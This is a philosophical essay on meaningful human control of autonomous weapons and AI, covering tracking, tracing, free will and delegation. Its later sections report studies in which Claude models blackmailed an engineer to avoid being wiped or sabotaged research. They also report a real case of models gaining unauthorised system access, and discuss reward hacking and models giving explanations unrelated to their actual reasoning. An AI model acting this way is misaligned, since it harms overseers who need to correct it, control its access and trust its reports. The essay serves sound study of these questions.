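The same test can be applied to a weapon if *p* is "there are children at the target" and the weapon's classification of the scene replaces the person's belief. The weapon should register children if and only if they are there, in good or bad light, and whether they are standing or sitting. A system that works with probabilities can pass without being infallible, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for the task.

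A good record does not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and labelled new photographs correctly. It was relying on snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf photographs but not the husky ones, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that learned to recognise army lorries from pictures taken at military bases might likewise be relying on the fences. Testers could check by showing it lorries without fences and fences without lorries. The hidden premise of the determinism argument, that the machine would decide as well as the officer, needs support from tests of this kind.

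Tracking requires a system to get the facts right and to respond to the human moral reasons that bear on them. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature but is unaffected by humidity. A weapon's behaviour should likewise change when the relevant reasons change, but not when irrelevant things do. A weapon that perfectly identified every child and attacked anyway would register the facts without responding to the reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven liken a system that fails at tracking to a person on powerful drugs, whose mind still causes their behaviour but no longer controls it rationally.

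The reasons a machine tracks need not be its operator's. A self-driving car should obey society's traffic laws, even if its owner has an unusual view of what they require. People can also improve tracking by changing a machine's surroundings instead of the machine itself. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if planners give it a separate lane without cyclists.

The reasons also don't have to be good ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They say the weapon tracks her reasons, and she is plainly culpable. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control and still be used for atrocities, so human control is not enough to make it morally acceptable.

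### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been unable to control the car, but we still hold him responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, he would not be responsible, and we would look for whoever did it. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for basing responsibility on an earlier choice in this way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Manuel Vargas, who observes that nearly every side in the free will debate relies on tracing. Libertarians can therefore use it too, which is another reason to doubt that they must think people stop being responsible for a decision when they delegate it to a machine.

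Responsibility for what a machine does may trace back to several people. Modern airliners have a system that swerves to avoid a collision, and in a split-second emergency the pilot is normally supposed to defer to it. The pilot has no time to examine the system then, so Van den Hoven argues that pilots must check beforehand, or get others to check, that the equipment will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips a check they could have made and later cannot prevent a crash, responsibility traces back to the missed check. If the pilot did everything properly, it may trace back to an engineer or inspector who did not. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can realistically check.

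Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person who helps to design, deploy or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

An army could fail to meet this requirement even if everyone acted in good faith. Suppose the programmers know exactly what the weapon cannot do, but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but nobody has trained them properly and they overestimate the weapon. The necessary understanding exists within the organisation, but no single person has enough of it.

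Naming a responsible officer in the regulations doesn't solve this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to obey the law in that particular place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently assess all this. They also think tracing can do more than identify someone to blame afterwards, since a commander who understands the weapon and feels responsible for it may decide not to launch it.

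### The officer launches a weapon

According to intelligence reports, the supply lorry will use the road between two and three in the afternoon, and no civilians will be nearby. The officer launches a weapon that will circle overhead and attack the lorry when it appears. At launch, he has good reason to want the attack. Each row of the table describes a later change that would make him want to stop it.

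| What changes | What must change for tracking to hold | Whom tracing may reach |
|---|---|---|
| A child walks up to the lorry | The weapon detects the child and holds its fire, or someone watching the road stops it | The officer, if he knew the weapon could not recognise children; a developer who knew this and hid it |
| The lorry's crew surrender | The weapon recognises the surrender and breaks off, or refers the decision to someone who can | The officer, if he knew it could not recognise surrender; a commander who knew this and approved it for such missions |
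| Headquarters withdraws the order | The cancellation reaches the weapon, which then abandons the attack | The officer, if he knowingly launched it with no way to recall it; someone at headquarters who failed to pass on the message |

Better sensors might be enough in the case of the child. Surrender is harder to recognise, because soldiers may wave a shirt, throw down their rifles or sit by the road, and some may be pretending. Better sensors wouldn't help with the withdrawn order, because the lorry, the crew and the road all look exactly as they did before. Only the reasons for attacking have changed, perhaps because the two sides have agreed a truce. A weapon with perfect sensors would still destroy the lorry if nobody could update it after the truce.

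The people in the last column are candidates, and in some versions of the story none of them would qualify. For example, the developers may have mentioned the problem with children in a manual that the officer never received.

### Whose reasons count?

People have many reasons at once, and these can conflict. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed arranging reasons on a scale from *proximal*, meaning close to the action, to *distal*. A driver may steer right because she wants to leave the motorway, which is a proximal reason. Her more distal reasons may be to get home and to be rested for work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a car should act on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel of her automated car because she feels like driving, but then fails to slow down for an obstruction. The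 car takes back control because safety is the more distal reason.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) distinguishes distal reasons, which explain why a system adopts a strategy, from proximal reasons, which explain how it carries the strategy out. A weapon that destroys the lorry during a truce follows the officer's immediate instruction perfectly but defeats the purpose behind it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same possibility for AI agents, whose proximal tracking can be "impeccable" while their distal tracking fails.

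Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that much of this work confuses reasons with intentions and plans. A motivating reason is the belief and desire on which someone acts. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly thinks it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. A weapon that tracked the officer's motivating reasons would attack a school bus if he mistook it for a troop carrier.

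Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. Drug addicts and people under hypnosis also act on beliefs and desires, but they lack control because they cannot respond to good reasons for doing something else. If tracking concerned only motivating reasons, the plausibility of Fischer and Ravizza's account would no longer support the theory.

This reading can make responsibility harder to assign. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, imply that everybody has the same moral reasons. The reason to spare the child then belongs equally to the officer and the designer, so knowing that a weapon tracks that reason does not tell us who is responsible for what the weapon does. Veluwenkamp says defenders of the theory could reject those moral theories, return to motivating reasons and find some other support, or use tracing alone to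 determine who is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers the last option, and the unlawful attack suggests that this is right. The commander had no good reason for the attack, so on the normative reading her weapon does not track the reasons it should. She is still responsible, because she understood the weapon and chose to use it.

However, a machine that responded only to good reasons might often disobey people. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. His decision is terrible, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. If it refused every request that lacked good reasons, its passengers would have little control over it. Keeping control "human" can therefore conflict with keeping it "meaningful". One compromise is to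 specify in advance which reasons a system may consider, so that a car must consider road safety but not the wisdom of the destination.

### When reasons do not settle what to do

Kozlovski's main objection is that tracking seems to assume that the reasons, once weighed, will favour one option, when often they don't. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but that doesn't make them equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should make law the better choice, and for many people it would not.

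Commanders face such choices too. Soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages and long service, and their superiors have sometimes negotiated with them and sometimes executed them. An officer dealing with a mutiny has to consider justice, deterrence, reconciliation and the state of the unit. Engineers could invent a common scale for these, score each one and have a computer add up the scores. The total would look precise, but Kozlovski thinks the calculation would be absurd because no common scale for them exists.

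This also makes tracing harder when a machine gives advice. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A, and cites A's age. The doctor can see that this is a reason in A's favour, but there were also good reasons to choose patient B. Unless she knows how the system resolved the conflict, she can't explain to B's family why A came first.

One proposal is for machines to make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle a choice, though a system that often did this might be of little use. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests that people can instead commit themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to pursue it. Someone who commits to the clarinet, for example, becomes a person for whom music matters more.

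Orwell's decision not to shoot the man holding up his trousers may have been a choice of this kind, since the law left him free to do either. An autonomous weapon in his place would need a rule for half-dressed soldiers, and whoever wrote it would be committing in advance to how every such soldier is treated. The rule could be merciful, but nobody would have taken a stand about this particular man. If Chang is right, that is a loss even if the weapon makes no mistakes. It is still a loss if determinism is true, because Chang's account, as Kozlovski presents it, does not require a commitment to be uncaused. The loss matters much less when the target is an unoccupied lorry, since few people would want to take a stand about one.

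### Four properties for developers

Engineers cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four more concrete properties that a system of people and AI should have.

1. *An explicit moral domain.* Developers of automated vehicles already define the roads and weather in which a vehicle can operate. They should also define where it morally ought to operate, and keep it within those boundaries.
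2. *Compatible pictures of the situation.* The people and the machine need to represent the task, and each other's limits, in ways that fit together. If a driver thinks the car is steering and the car's software treats the driver as being in charge, nobody is steering.
3. *Ability and authority to match responsibility.* People should be responsible only for what they have authority over, and have authority only over what they are able to do. A driver may have the final say over an automated car but be unable to use it if the car gives a warning at the last second.
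4. *Links between the machine's actions and human decisions.* People whose decisions affect the system should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and investigators should be able to work back from any outcome to the decisions behind it. This requires good records.

The third property would protect the officer from becoming a scapegoat. If he has three seconds to veto a strike but needs thirty to understand the images, his authority exceeds his ability, and he should not bear full responsibility for failing to stop the strike.

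Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four properties as necessary but do not claim they are sufficient. Each comes in degrees, and nobody has worked out how much of each a given system needs. Researchers have begun to measure some of this. For partly automated cars, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines data on how people drive with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have. Both are useful because a driver may feel in control of a car that would not respond in time.

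### Setting limits before launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks the tracking condition, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to weapons, is too strict. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) describes an office thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the room to suit him. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit and may become ill in the cold. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason to keep the room warm, but Wood argues that the owner still controls it and just forgot to change the setting.

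Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer the thermostat example, because they test the person and the device together, and the owner could have responded to his colleague's needs when he set the thermostat. They also accept that a commander can control a weapon that cannot detect important moral reasons, provided she knows its limits. Wood has a stronger point about the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complain that autonomous weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires, but the law requires people to use weapons properly and does not require the weapons themselves to reason.

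Wood concludes that people can control a weapon through limits they set before launch, even if nobody can supervise or recall it afterwards. His example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can reliably distinguish tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. She can also add a camera, require several sensors to agree before it attacks, give it a list of markings it must never strike, and program it to switch off after an hour. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whose work Calvert reviews, call this "boxed autonomy". They contrast it with supervised autonomy, in which a person watches throughout and can intervene, and denied autonomy, in which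 a person controls every critical event.

Wood adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for an attack, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks it is enough for people to be in the policy loop. Soldiers already accept this with other weapons. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot call it back or be certain that no civilians are inside, but controls the grenade by deciding whether and where to throw it.

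Limits set in advance would help the officer with some of the changes in the table more than others. He can make it unlikely that a child will appear by choosing the right road and hour, but he has much less influence over whether the crew surrender. If headquarters withdraws the order, only the time limit helps, and the weapon may attack before that limit expires. Little can change in the seconds before a grenade explodes, but Wood accepts that commanders need to take more precautions as the delay and distance increase. He also excludes weapons that continue to learn after launch, since the commander would no longer know what they might do. With these qualifications, his argument seems sound for short missions in places where people can predict what the weapon will encounter, and weak for long missions in a city.

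Wood also explains why keeping a person in the firing loop may achieve little. He calls a machine "will-extending" if it carries out what a competent user has decided to do, and "will-offloading" if it leads the user to stop deciding. His main example of will-offloading is software that recommends targets to an officer. An officer who approved every strike but merely agreed with the computer each time would have less control than a commander who launched a weapon she understood, within limits she had thought about, and never touched it again. Wood does not think all such software has this effect, and says much depends on its design and its users' training.

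### Could a fully autonomous weapon meet both conditions?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought in 2018 that the robots of the time would fail the tracking condition if armies let them start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. But they allowed that a highly autonomous weapon could one day be under meaningful human control. It would have to respond to the morally relevant features of its surroundings, and somebody would have to understand it and accept responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a human to approve each strike. Armies would also need suitable training and institutions, and would have to use the weapon only in the right kinds of operation.

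People who favour delegation can welcome this. They can also accept the theory without agreeing that people make good decisions. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) points out, in a discussion of emergency services, that meaningful human control does not imply that human judgement is always better than automation. If a machine recognises children more reliably than the officer does, tracking may even be a reason to let the machine identify them.

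Some critics will think this concedes too much. Battaglia distinguishes the autonomy of a moral agent from the "autonomy" of a machine, which is only a capacity to operate without help, and thinks this difference supports the moral objection to giving machines authority over life and death. A weapon could satisfy both tracking and tracing and still be open to that objection, so people who make the objection also need the argument from dignity. The distinction is also a reason to insist on tracing, because a machine that is not a moral agent cannot be held responsible for a death, so a person must be.

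Even if determinism is true, people can lose control by delegating decisions to machines. An officer keeps a good deal of control when he launches a weapon that he can recall and whose limits he understands, but he gives up most of it when he launches one that nobody understands or can stop. Determinism would apply equally to both launches, so it cannot remove this difference.

The theory also excludes some machines that a supporter of delegation might want to use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system that does not respond to human reasons is outside meaningful human control, even if it efficiently achieves morally worthy goals. A machine might respond very well to the moral reasons in a situation without responding to what any person thought about them. Someone who trusts such a machine more than the officer will want to know why its independence should count against it.

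## If AI also responds to reasons, why not let it decide?

Someone who trusts a machine more than the officer doesn't have to claim that the officer lacks control. On the compatibilist account, he has control on Monday because he can recognise reasons and act on them, and a machine might be able to do the same. Compatibilism then seems to help the case for delegation. The revised argument is this:

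1. Control over a decision consists in making it through a process that responds to reasons.
2. An AI system can respond to reasons at least as well as the person it replaces.
3. So when the AI system decides, the decision is under as much control as before, and delegating it loses nothing.

This is the strongest revision of the determinism argument. It no longer depends on denying free will, and step 2 makes the original's hidden premise explicit. Opponents can deny that machines respond to reasons as people do. They can also accept step 2 and question step 3, which treats control over a decision as the same thing whoever has it.

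### What a machine would need

List offers the fullest case that a machine could have free will. He applies to AI the theory he developed for people, which sets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency:* the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities:* there are different courses of action it could take.
- *Causal control:* its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

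List judges whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter could have chosen several parties, compared them and picked one. People who ask why a self-driving car drove on when it should have stopped expect the same kind of explanation. List concludes that when we explain a system's behaviour as that of an agent, we have already assumed that it had alternatives.

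Causal control has a more exact test. A state of the system is a "difference-making cause" of an action if two things are true:

- Without that state, the system would not have performed the action.
- With that state, in other similar circumstances, it would still have performed the action.

Suppose a weapon attacks because it represents the vehicle below as an enemy lorry. It would not have attacked if it had represented the vehicle as a bus, and it would still have attacked if it had represented an enemy lorry on a cloudier day. The representation therefore passes both parts of the test. The exact pattern of voltages in the weapon's chips fails the first part, because a slightly different pattern that also represented an enemy lorry would have led to the same attack.

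List argues that a machine can have alternatives even if a deterministic program settles every output, for the same reason that people can. The exact state of the machine's logic gates permits only one next state, but the description "has identified a vehicle and has not yet chosen" fits many exact states, some of which may lead to an attack while others do not. Critics who said that the officer's hidden molecular state ruled out refusal can say the same about the machine's electronic state, but this argument gives them no reason to favour the officer.

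List would attribute free will to a system only where treating it as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than a description that doesn't mention choice. Even a chess computer may seem to meet the conditions for free will, since it considers every legal move and picks the one it scores highest. But List replies that a fixed rule leading from each position to the next describes the computer just as well.

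This seems to make free will depend on how little we understand the machine. A language model may look like an agent because nobody can follow the billions of calculations inside it. List would answer that a good explanation is only evidence of agency and doesn't create it. The officer would not lose his goals if a neuroscientist mapped his brain. Still, the evidence is weaker when we lack a rival explanation only because nobody has worked one out.

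Meeting the conditions for free will would also not be enough to justify letting an AI decide. List distinguishes free will from the capacity for moral responsibility, which also requires moral judgement. He thinks it plausible that great apes have free will, but that would not justify putting one in charge of a missile. Causal control requires that a machine's goals affect what it does, but not that those goals take account of a child on the road.

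### Agents that set their own goals

List does not try to settle whether any current system has free will. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some already do. He considers agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a means of acting, which lets them set their own goals, plan how to reach them and adjust their tactics. His two test cases, described in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela told The Debrief that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand such agents and predict what they will do.

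He calls this "functional" free will, to distinguish it from a "physical" kind. List would drop the adjective because it might suggest a lesser kind of free will, and he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. Martela's examples matter more than the label, because Voyager makes its choices in a game and the drone is hypothetical, with whatever abilities its inventor gave it. They show that it can be useful to describe such systems as choosing, but they provide little evidence of how well a real drone would choose. Martela does not treat free will as a qualification for command either. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he compares AI to someone approaching adulthood who faces complex moral problems, and wants developers to know enough moral philosophy to teach it well.

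Some libertarians would also accept that machines could have free will. Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, holds that free will requires an undetermined world, but treats the mind as an ordinary causal process. On this view, babies have no free will. They choose from instinct or at random, remember which results were good or bad, and gradually build up a self that influences their later choices, and through them its own development. Søvik argues that a robot that learned similarly from its own history could have a degree of free will and responsibility even if it had no experiences. A libertarian therefore cannot assume that people have a power that machines will always lack.

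### Reasons or rewards?

The next objection is that AI systems only imitate responsiveness to reasons. Developers often train a language model by having people compare pairs of answers. A second program, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this makes the model sensitive to scores, whereas guidance control requires sensitivity to moral reasons.

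Spizzirri compares a calculator with a table that lists "2" as the answer to "1+1". The table gives the right answer without doing any arithmetic, and nobody could tell the two apart by asking only that question. Similarly, a model that pursues high scores and one that cares about honesty may behave identically in training and differently elsewhere. For example, developers might reward clear explanations because they want to know how the model reached its answers. A capable model could learn to give clear, convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached those answers.

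Spizzirri argues that more frequent retraining would not solve this because it replaces one fixed target with a newer one. A system that really responded to moral reasons would have to revise its aims, and the concepts it uses to understand them, through continuing contact with people who argue about right and wrong. Spizzirri admits that such a system might develop values that people did not want or could not easily check.

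The philosopher Ville Kokko describes a similar fault in *Free Will, Reasons-Responsiveness and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper in the proceedings of AISB, a British society for AI research. An AI playing a computer game may discover that it can raise its score by moving back and forth on the spot, and never try to finish. Kokko calls such an AI a partial agent, because it has a single goal and nothing to weigh against it. A human runner told to reach a flag in a field would go round a wall, and would usually stop for someone lying injured on the way. Kokko thinks responsiveness to reasons means considering all one's reasons together, and that it comes in degrees.

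Kokko also amends List's theory. If a free choice must be undetermined at the level of psychology, then an agent who sees that one option is clearly better might still take the worse one for no reason. Kokko therefore keeps the set of options open but lets the agent's reasons determine which one it picks. On this version, reliably sparing the bus does not make an officer or a machine less free.

Kokko is more hopeful than Spizzirri about where AI is heading. A machine that could pursue a goal in many different environments would have to weigh aims and means flexibly, so more capable machines might also respond better to reasons. Kokko concedes that such a machine might still deliberately turn against people.

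Spizzirri's conclusion seems too quick. Training on rewards produces an internal process that might be sensitive to scores, to the reasons behind them or to something else. Children also learn partly from praise and blame. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that blame works mainly by attaching an unpleasant feeling to wrongdoing, and that in this respect people are "programming one another". If learning from rewards ruled out responsiveness to reasons, many people who were brought up well would lack it too. Spizzirri acknowledges having no test that could distinguish real responsiveness from a good imitation in a particular system. Until someone devises one, the best evidence is how models behave when their circumstances change.

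### How far good conduct carries over

Guidance control requires a process that would respond to different reasons across an understandable range of situations. Researchers can look for this by training a model to behave well in some situations and testing it in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this at Anthropic with older versions of Claude in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested the model in fictional dilemmas. In one, it learned from emails that an engineer was about to wipe it and was having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

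The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In the most efficient training material, which was quite different from the tests, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave them thoughtful advice. It worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times its size, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

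So good conduct can carry over from advising other people to acting, which is some evidence that training taught the model more than a list of forbidden actions. But it does not always carry over. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. And in a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A name is no reason for or against sabotage, so this result casts doubt on how much the model's good conduct depended on reasons.

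Training a model to behave well does not settle which values it learns, either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about the principles they were supposed to follow before training them to behave well. Two models could then receive the same training and still adopt different values because they had read different documents first.

The problem was still unsolved in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models. This work has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the reasoning they do write reveals less about why they acted.

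In a real case from the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to computer systems during cybersecurity tests for which their operators had removed some safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. People have these faults too. An officer who badly wants a strike to go ahead may read a doubtful image as a lorry, which is a failure to recognise reasons.

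These findings suggest that current models respond to reasons unevenly, and that they may fail where nobody would expect a person to. They do not show that the models are unresponsive to reasons. People also behave worse in unfamiliar surroundings, and no army tests its officers in all of them. But if a model's responsiveness is uneven, a good test result supports delegation mainly in conditions like those of the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a perfect score on their tests does not guarantee safe behaviour everywhere. Step 2 of the revised argument may already be true of some routine decisions, but it is much harder to establish for war, where untested situations keep arising.

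### Acting for the right reasons

Some philosophers would object to letting a later model decide whom to kill even if it passed every test anyone could devise. According to *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser were dissatisfied with objections that depend on the flaws of particular machines, since engineers might fix those flaws.

They first argue that nobody can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules. Rules about whom a soldier may attack have exceptions, and recognising when even a good rule applies takes judgement. A machine that only follows rules will therefore get some cases wrong. This argument is less persuasive for trained models than it was in 2015, when it was natural to imagine programmers writing the rules. A critic can insist that a trained network is still one enormous rule, but a sufficiently detailed description of the officer's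 brain might be one too.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have another argument, which applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group and joins the army when his country goes to war against them. The war is just, he obeys the law, and he kills only people a good soldier would also have killed. Most of us would still not want the army to send him. They think a machine has a related defect. It has no attitudes that could amount to treating a fact as a reason, so it kills the right people for no reason at all, like a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations.

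List would dispute that description, since he thinks we have good grounds to attribute beliefs and goals to some AI systems. He cites a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which found that language models form internal representations of places and dates that stay stable when the wording of a question changes.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz would not consider such representations enough. In 2021 she compared algorithms to the zombies in philosophers' thought experiments, which behave exactly like people but experience nothing. She argues that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain is like. On her view, a machine that feels nothing can have "avoid suffering" on a list, perhaps with a number for its importance, but it cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons. A man born unable to feel physical pain can still know why he should not burn anyone,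 but he has felt fear and grief, so his case does not show that a being without any feelings could understand what it means to hurt someone. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, likewise find it plausible that robots will lack capacities such as empathy, which seem essential to human moral decisions.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that, despite their objection, it might be right to use machines that made significantly fewer moral mistakes than soldiers. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) goes further and criticizes them for comparing the machine with an ideal soldier, since real soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred or revenge. A weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Gogoshin adds that we ordinarily praise and blame people based on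 what they do, because nobody can observe their reasons directly.

Part of what disturbs us about the racist soldier is surely what he might do when nobody is watching. The same worry applies to a machine if we don't know what causes its good conduct. The experiments with Claude suggest that this worry has a practical basis, since training that included reasons worked better than training on good actions alone. However, the reasons in those examples were explanations that the model gave to users, which may differ from whatever produced its behaviour. Without this worry, the remaining objection is close to the one from dignity, that someone should understand what the victim is losing. That objection deserves some weight, but it is hard to believe that it would justify many additional civilian deaths.

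### Whose control?

Even if step 2 is true and the machine responds to reasons as well as any officer, step 3 does not follow. An example without machines shows why. Ana is moving abroad, so she gives her brother Luis legal authority to sell the house they inherited from their mother. She hopes a family will buy it. Luis receives a higher offer from a developer who plans to knock it down, thinks carefully about the reasons on each side, and accepts. Luis is a competent adult with as much free will as anyone, and he was in full control of his choice, but Ana still had no control over what happened to the house.

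The revised argument treats two questions as one. Whether Luis controls his own choices depends on how he makes them. Whether Ana controls the outcome depends on whether she can instruct him, find out what he is doing and stop him. Step 1 is about the decider's control over the choice, while people who demand human control of AI want to know whether people still have a say in what happens. Any combination of answers is possible:

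| | People control the outcome | People do not control the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The decider controls its own choices | A lawyer who follows a client's instructions and whom the client can dismiss | A ruler whom nobody can instruct or remove |
| The decider does not control its own choices | A simple weapon that a commander uses within limits she understands | A simple weapon that nobody understands or can stop |

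A machine that became able to respond to reasons would not necessarily come under more human control. It might even come under less, because a machine that can weigh its instructions can also reject them. An ordinary missile never refuses an order, but one with good judgement might. Its refusal would be welcome if the order were unlawful, but it might also refuse an order to turn back.

MacIntosh likens deploying a robot to deploying a soldier, and also to sending a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. The comparison is fair, but clients still give something up when a lawyer speaks for them, which is one reason they want to be able to give instructions, change lawyers and complain about bad ones. This is so whether or not determinism is true. If Luis's upbringing made it certain that he would accept the developer's offer, Ana still lost the decision when she signed it over to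 him.

### When the loss is acceptable

People give up decisions all the time and are often better off for it. A patient under anaesthetic cannot direct the surgeon, who may have to make difficult choices before the patient wakes. She accepts this because she agreed to the operation's limited purpose, she has reason to think the surgeon wants her to recover, and the surgeon will have to explain anything that goes wrong. Delegating to a machine could be acceptable under similar conditions, but each is harder to meet.

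The delegate's values matter most when nobody can give complete instructions. Ana would have lost less if Luis had cared who lived in the house. With AI, the delegate's values come partly from a company. Martela points out in the Aalto University article that developers who instruct AI to behave in a certain way also pass on their own moral convictions. An officer who leaves a decision to a model is therefore relying on the people who trained it, whom he has probably never met. Training carries over unevenly, so those people cannot be sure which values they have passed on.

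Accountability gives a delegate a reason to be careful, provided the delegate can respond to that reason. Kokko argues that holding an AI system responsible makes practical sense only if it can treat the prospect of being held responsible as a reason. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should build military robots that respond appropriately to blame, since any robot that has to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes get it wrong. Responding to blame would make a robot easier to correct. But people can blame a robot only after it has made a mistake, and only if they find out about it.

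The power to remove a delegate protects people who have misjudged the delegate's values. If Ana has authorised Luis to sell her house, she can prevent a bad sale by cancelling his authority while he is still considering offers, but cancelling it after the sale won't get the house back. A missile strike can't be undone either, so dismissing the machine afterwards protects only the people it would have harmed later. A machine may also be harder to dismiss than a person. A bad officer holds one post and eventually retires, while an army might use the same model in thousands of posts and have nobody left who could do the work without it.

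Supporters of delegation may reply that all this matters only when the AI might decide worse than we do, and that we should prefer a wiser decider. The standard need not be high, since Arkin compares machines with the average soldier. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* notes that his low opinion of the average soldier rests mainly on a US Army medical study from the Iraq War, in which troops admitted to war crimes and described others that nobody had reported. MacIntosh goes much further, arguing that we should automate the making, administration and enforcement of law as much as possible because designers can free machines of human biases.

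This reply is powerful when applied to a single strike. The officer has no right to make worse decisions about other people's lives just to keep those decisions his own. If a machine reliably killed fewer civilians, his wish to stay in charge would be a poor reason to refuse it.

The reply is weaker when people are deciding about their own lives. Luis may be a better judge of careers and partners than Ana, but she is still entitled to choose her own. She can value living by her own judgement even if that judgement has causes and is sometimes bad. Citizens have a similar interest in making their own laws. Under MacIntosh's proposal they might get better laws, but they would have less say in what counted as better. Someone who cares only about results will not consider this a serious loss, but most people seem to disagree, since they would not give their vote to a wiser neighbour.

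The reply also assumes that we can tell who is wiser. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger compares the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection with those of a median human. He thinks the choice is close and that he would probably pick Claude, but he remains very worried about future models. These views are consistent, because a good impression of one model is limited evidence about its successors, and people find it harder to check the work of a delegate who is cleverer than they are.

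A truly wise machine would know that people could not yet distinguish it from a convincing imitation, so it would have good reason to explain its decisions and let people correct it. If it resisted removal merely because it was sure of its own judgement, that would be some evidence against its wisdom. People who can overrule such a machine will sometimes do so wrongly, and in war a wrong correction can kill people. The case for keeping that power over a particular kind of decision therefore weakens as the machine builds up a good record in varied conditions, though less so where a mistake could not be reversed.

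## Who is responsible when a machine decides?

Being able to overrule a machine doesn't help anyone it has already killed by mistake. Suppose the officer's weapon destroys the supply lorry and kills the crew just after they have climbed out and raised their hands. If a soldier had fired on them, prosecutors would know whom to charge. But the officer didn't choose to kill men who were surrendering, the programmers didn't foresee it, and a weapon cannot stand trial. If it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible, there is a responsibility gap, and we do seem to lose something by delegating the decision.

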